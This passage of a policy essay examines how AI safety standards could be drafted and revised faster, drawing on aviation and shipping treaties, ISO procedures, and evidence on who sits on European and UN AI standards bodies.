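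In the British institute's simulated attack on a company network, the average number of steps completed rose nearly sixfold between models released in August 2024 and those released in February 2026, and by April 2026 one model had finished the whole attack. By comparison, a committee that started an ISO standard on the default route in August 2024 could still be drafting it in 2027. The first two premises are therefore largely true, at least for hacking.

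The breadth of the subject also affects how long drafting takes. Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps*, by a former South Korean delegate to the UN's talks on cybersecurity, compares those talks with the vehicle forum's work. The UN began discussing norms for states in cyberspace in 1998 and took until 2015 to establish that international law applied there. The vehicle forum took up car cybersecurity in 2018 and approved a binding regulation in 2020. The comparison is a little unfair, because one group was discussing how states behave in conflict and the other how manufacturers protect cars. Still, it suggests that drafters can save more time by choosing a narrow subject than by shortening a comment period.

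### One duty in three layers

New models make only some parts of a text obsolete. A duty to tell a server's owner about a break-in will suit the models of 2030 as well as those of 2026, but a limit of ten steps on a particular simulated network may be out of date within a year. Drafters can put these two kinds of rule in separate documents, each with its own revision procedure.

Aviation has kept general duties separate from technical standards for decades. The Chicago Convention contains the duties, while its 19 annexes and six sets of operating procedures hold over 12,000 standards and recommended practices. ICAO is constantly revising many of these, which it can do without reopening the treaty.

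A duty to test models for hacking ability could have the layers below. The times are suggestions.

| Layer | Text | Who can change it | Time to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Before release, a developer shall test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, and shall apply controls that match the result. | All parties, by ratification | Years |
| Annex | A model needs an independent assessment if it takes over an undefended company network in at least one attempt in five. | The parties, unless enough of them object | About a year |
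| Manual | Testers use the listed network, make at least ten attempts, and raise the token budget until results stop improving. | A joint expert group, with published reasons | About two months |

The model that completed the British attack in three of ten attempts would need an independent assessment. If, a year later, nearly every new model succeeded every time, the expert group could replace the network in the manual with a more realistic one, and governments could decide separately whether the limit in the annex still made sense. A limit of ten of 32 steps would have become meaningless once the network changed. The annex should therefore describe a real-world result and leave the test details to the manual.

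Under this arrangement, however, a change to the manual can alter policy without any government agreeing to it. Suppose a model takes over the network in 15% of attempts on a small token budget and 25% on a large one. If the expert group switches from the large budget to the small one to save money, the model no longer needs an assessment, even though the limit is still 20%. To prevent this, the group could test several recent models under both the old and the new method and publish the results. If the new method changed whether any of them needed an assessment, the revision would have to go through the slower procedure for the annex.

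### Tacit acceptance

Shipping provides the best evidence that correcting a text can be quicker than writing it. Under early shipping conventions, an amendment usually took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments had little reason to hurry, and the number of acceptances needed grew as more states joined. A convention might enter into force with 15 ratifications, but once it had 90 parties, an amendment would need 60 acceptances.

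IMO adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS six times between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect because too few governments accepted them. Governments had intended to keep the convention current through periodic amendments, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*. In 1974 they instead adopted a new convention that incorporated the changes.

The 1974 convention treats silence as consent, a procedure called tacit acceptance:

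1. IMO adopts an amendment to one of the technical annexes and sends it to the parties.
2. The parties normally have two years to object, though the Maritime Safety Committee can shorten this to one.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise the parties are deemed to have accepted it, and it enters into force.

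Amendments to IMO's founding convention still need explicit acceptance by two thirds of the members. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* lists one amendment from 1991 that entered into force in 2008, another from 1993 that entered into force in 2002, and a third from December 2021 as not yet in force. Lack of urgency can hardly explain a 17-year delay, even if governments care less about how IMO runs itself than about safety rules such as those for fire doors.

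Under the same rule, eleven objections would stop an amendment to the annex of an AI agreement with 30 members. The rule on tonnage would be harder to copy. The nearest equivalent of tonnage is probably the computing power that a country's companies use to train frontier models, and the United States might account for more than half of that. A clause based on computing power could make membership more acceptable to the United States, but it would also let the country block every revision alone.

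Tacit acceptance puts governments with few specialists at a disadvantage, because an amendment that nobody in the ministry has read still binds the country. A working paper published by ICAO describes a related problem in aviation, where states struggled to implement new standards because the dates were not achievable. A quick procedure for AI should therefore include practical help and perhaps a later date for countries that ask for one.

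### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces governments to look at a text again, but people tend to extend deadlines they cannot meet. ISO can cancel a project that misses its limit dates. Yet when an ISO committee on trade data had 24 months to revise a directory, its project leader concluded within four months that this was too short. ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024) records an extension to 36 months. The European AI standards also got a new deadline.

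Drafters need to decide what applies if the parties don't renew the clause. If it simply lapses, governments that oppose the limit gain by delaying, so the fallback could be stricter than the limit it replaces. For example, once the limit in the annex expired, every frontier model would need an independent assessment until the parties agreed on a new limit. But governments that want stricter rules could then block the renewal. A fallback that all parties could accept for a year or two is safer than one severe enough to invite this.

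### Standards that come too early

Other critics have the opposite worry, that an early standard will lock in a weak method. Once companies have trained staff in a method and auditors sell certificates for it, both will resist a better one. Later drafters may also copy the early text because it is already there.

The best support for this worry comes from ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), American companies pressed Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's standard on quality management, and the dispute delayed the start of work on that standard by more than a year. The European Commission eventually ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because of its definition of risk. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committees said nobody had challenged the definition internationally until Europe wanted to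 use it in regulation. More than a third of the European standards then in preparation were highly similar to international ones.

Defenders of early standards can point out that Europe eventually rejected the text. They can also argue that delaying a common test leaves each developer using its own, and that outsiders have no procedure for replacing those tests.

The worry that standards will be hard to replace is more convincing when a law accepts them as proof of compliance, because companies then have a legal interest in keeping them. It applies less to a provisional method used only to decide which models need closer study. Drafters could reduce the risk by letting a developer propose a better test, provided the developer also runs the old one for a year. Regulators could then compare the two before dropping either.

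### Who writes the standards

Tacit acceptance and a manual managed by experts both give more power to the people who attend meetings, so who attends matters more in a faster system. Nobody has published a full account of who attends AI standards meetings. The most detailed evidence covers JTC 21, the joint CEN-CENELEC committee that writes the AI Act's standards, and the national committees that contribute to it.

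| Group | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 143 people who appeared to belong to JTC 21 | Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites | 38% from companies, 17% from consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society |
| Experts in JTC 21's working groups | The committee's inclusiveness group sent out a questionnaire in March 2025 | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |
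| French national committee on AI | Corporate Europe Observatory counted the published members | More than half from industry, 18% academics and researchers, 4% from civil society |
| British national committee on AI | The same | More than half from industry, about 20% academics, two of 89 members from civil society |
| Dutch national committee on AI | The same | 30 of 52 members from industry |

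The apparent contradiction between the two counts of JTC 21 may come mainly from how they treat consultants. Without the consultancies, the share from companies falls from 55% to 38%. If the questionnaire counted consultants as independents, that alone could turn an industry majority into a minority. Nobody outside the committee can check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

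The LinkedIn count covers less than half of the committee, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts at more than 300 experts. An employee of a company that advertises its standards work is probably more likely than a civil servant to mention committee membership on LinkedIn, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online.

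Membership is also a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work in practice and at most five wrote the standards. National delegations cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and had the same line manager. The four organisations that the EU funds to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote.

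The European Commission defends industry's large role on the grounds that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. These are fair reasons to include many engineers, but they don't explain why the public may not know who employs those engineers.

There is much less data on participation by poorer countries. JTC 21 is European, so it can't provide any, and the international subcommittee's count of 40 participating national bodies doesn't show who attends or speaks. According to the Berliner Zeitung, António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. The absence of such countries affects the content of standards as well as their fairness. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that models performed markedly worse in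 African languages and Caribbean creoles. A committee with nobody who speaks those languages could easily approve a safety test that leaves them out.

### The UN's commission

In July 2026 the UN's telecoms agency, the ITU, launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Stokel-Walker reports that it has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but that neither the American nor the Chinese government takes part.

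More than 45 organisations and experts complained that civil society and academia were missing from the commission. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), they argue that such groups too often get to comment only after others have set the priorities. They ask for independent seats on the commission, a permanent channel for outside expertise, and an explanation of how the commission relates to the UN's other AI bodies.

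The AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* says that new members will join and that its work will complement those other bodies. The commission meets once a year and issues calls to action, so a seat on it offers less influence over technical rules than a place in a JTC 21 working group. The complaint still has some merit, because the commission considers how much intervention responsible AI requires with help from companies that would bear the cost, but without the people who study the harm.

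### What wider participation costs in time

Publishing each committee member's employer would take almost no time. Corporate Europe Observatory has asked for this and for consultants to name their clients. The European Commission opposes applying the stricter rules for its own expert groups to these committees, because a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies. Disclosure alone, however, would not exclude anyone. The European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, is looking into the matter. According to its *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Commission replied in February 2026, and the inquiry was still open in May.

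The main drawback of funded seats is the expense. The EU gives the four organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, only part of which concerns AI. The funding has given them some influence, since the organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. New members also slow a committee at first. The presentation to EU governments lists the large number of experts new to drafting as one of the difficulties, and one non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Prompt access and a short training course would help newcomers without delaying anyone else.

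Publishing drafts need not cause much delay if people can comment while the drafters keep working. European standards bodies keep working documents confidential until the public enquiry, partly because they sell the finished text. A multilateral group that paid for drafting with public funds would not have this reason for confidentiality.

Replying to comments with written reasons takes the most work. If a draft attracted 2,000 comments and each reply took 15 minutes, the work would take 500 hours, or about three months for one editor and a little over a week for ten. Drafters could save more time by answering similar comments together.

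Europe chose another way to save time. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that certain AI standards would skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. The drafters would address comments from the enquiry in the next version. According to the law firm CMS, critics object that a smaller drafting group and compressed steps weaken consensus. The comparable final ballot at ISO takes eight weeks, so skipping the vote probably saves a modest amount of time.

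Keeping the enquiry and dropping the vote was sensible, because the enquiry is open to people who don't belong to a standards body. Postponing every comment was less sensible, because if someone shows during the enquiry that a test misses the danger it is meant to detect, companies will spend a year or more complying with a test the drafters know is faulty. A multilateral group could postpone comments on style and structure but require a written answer, before publication, to any objection that the text fails to do what the treaty requires. That might add a month or two, far less than Europe lost in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001.
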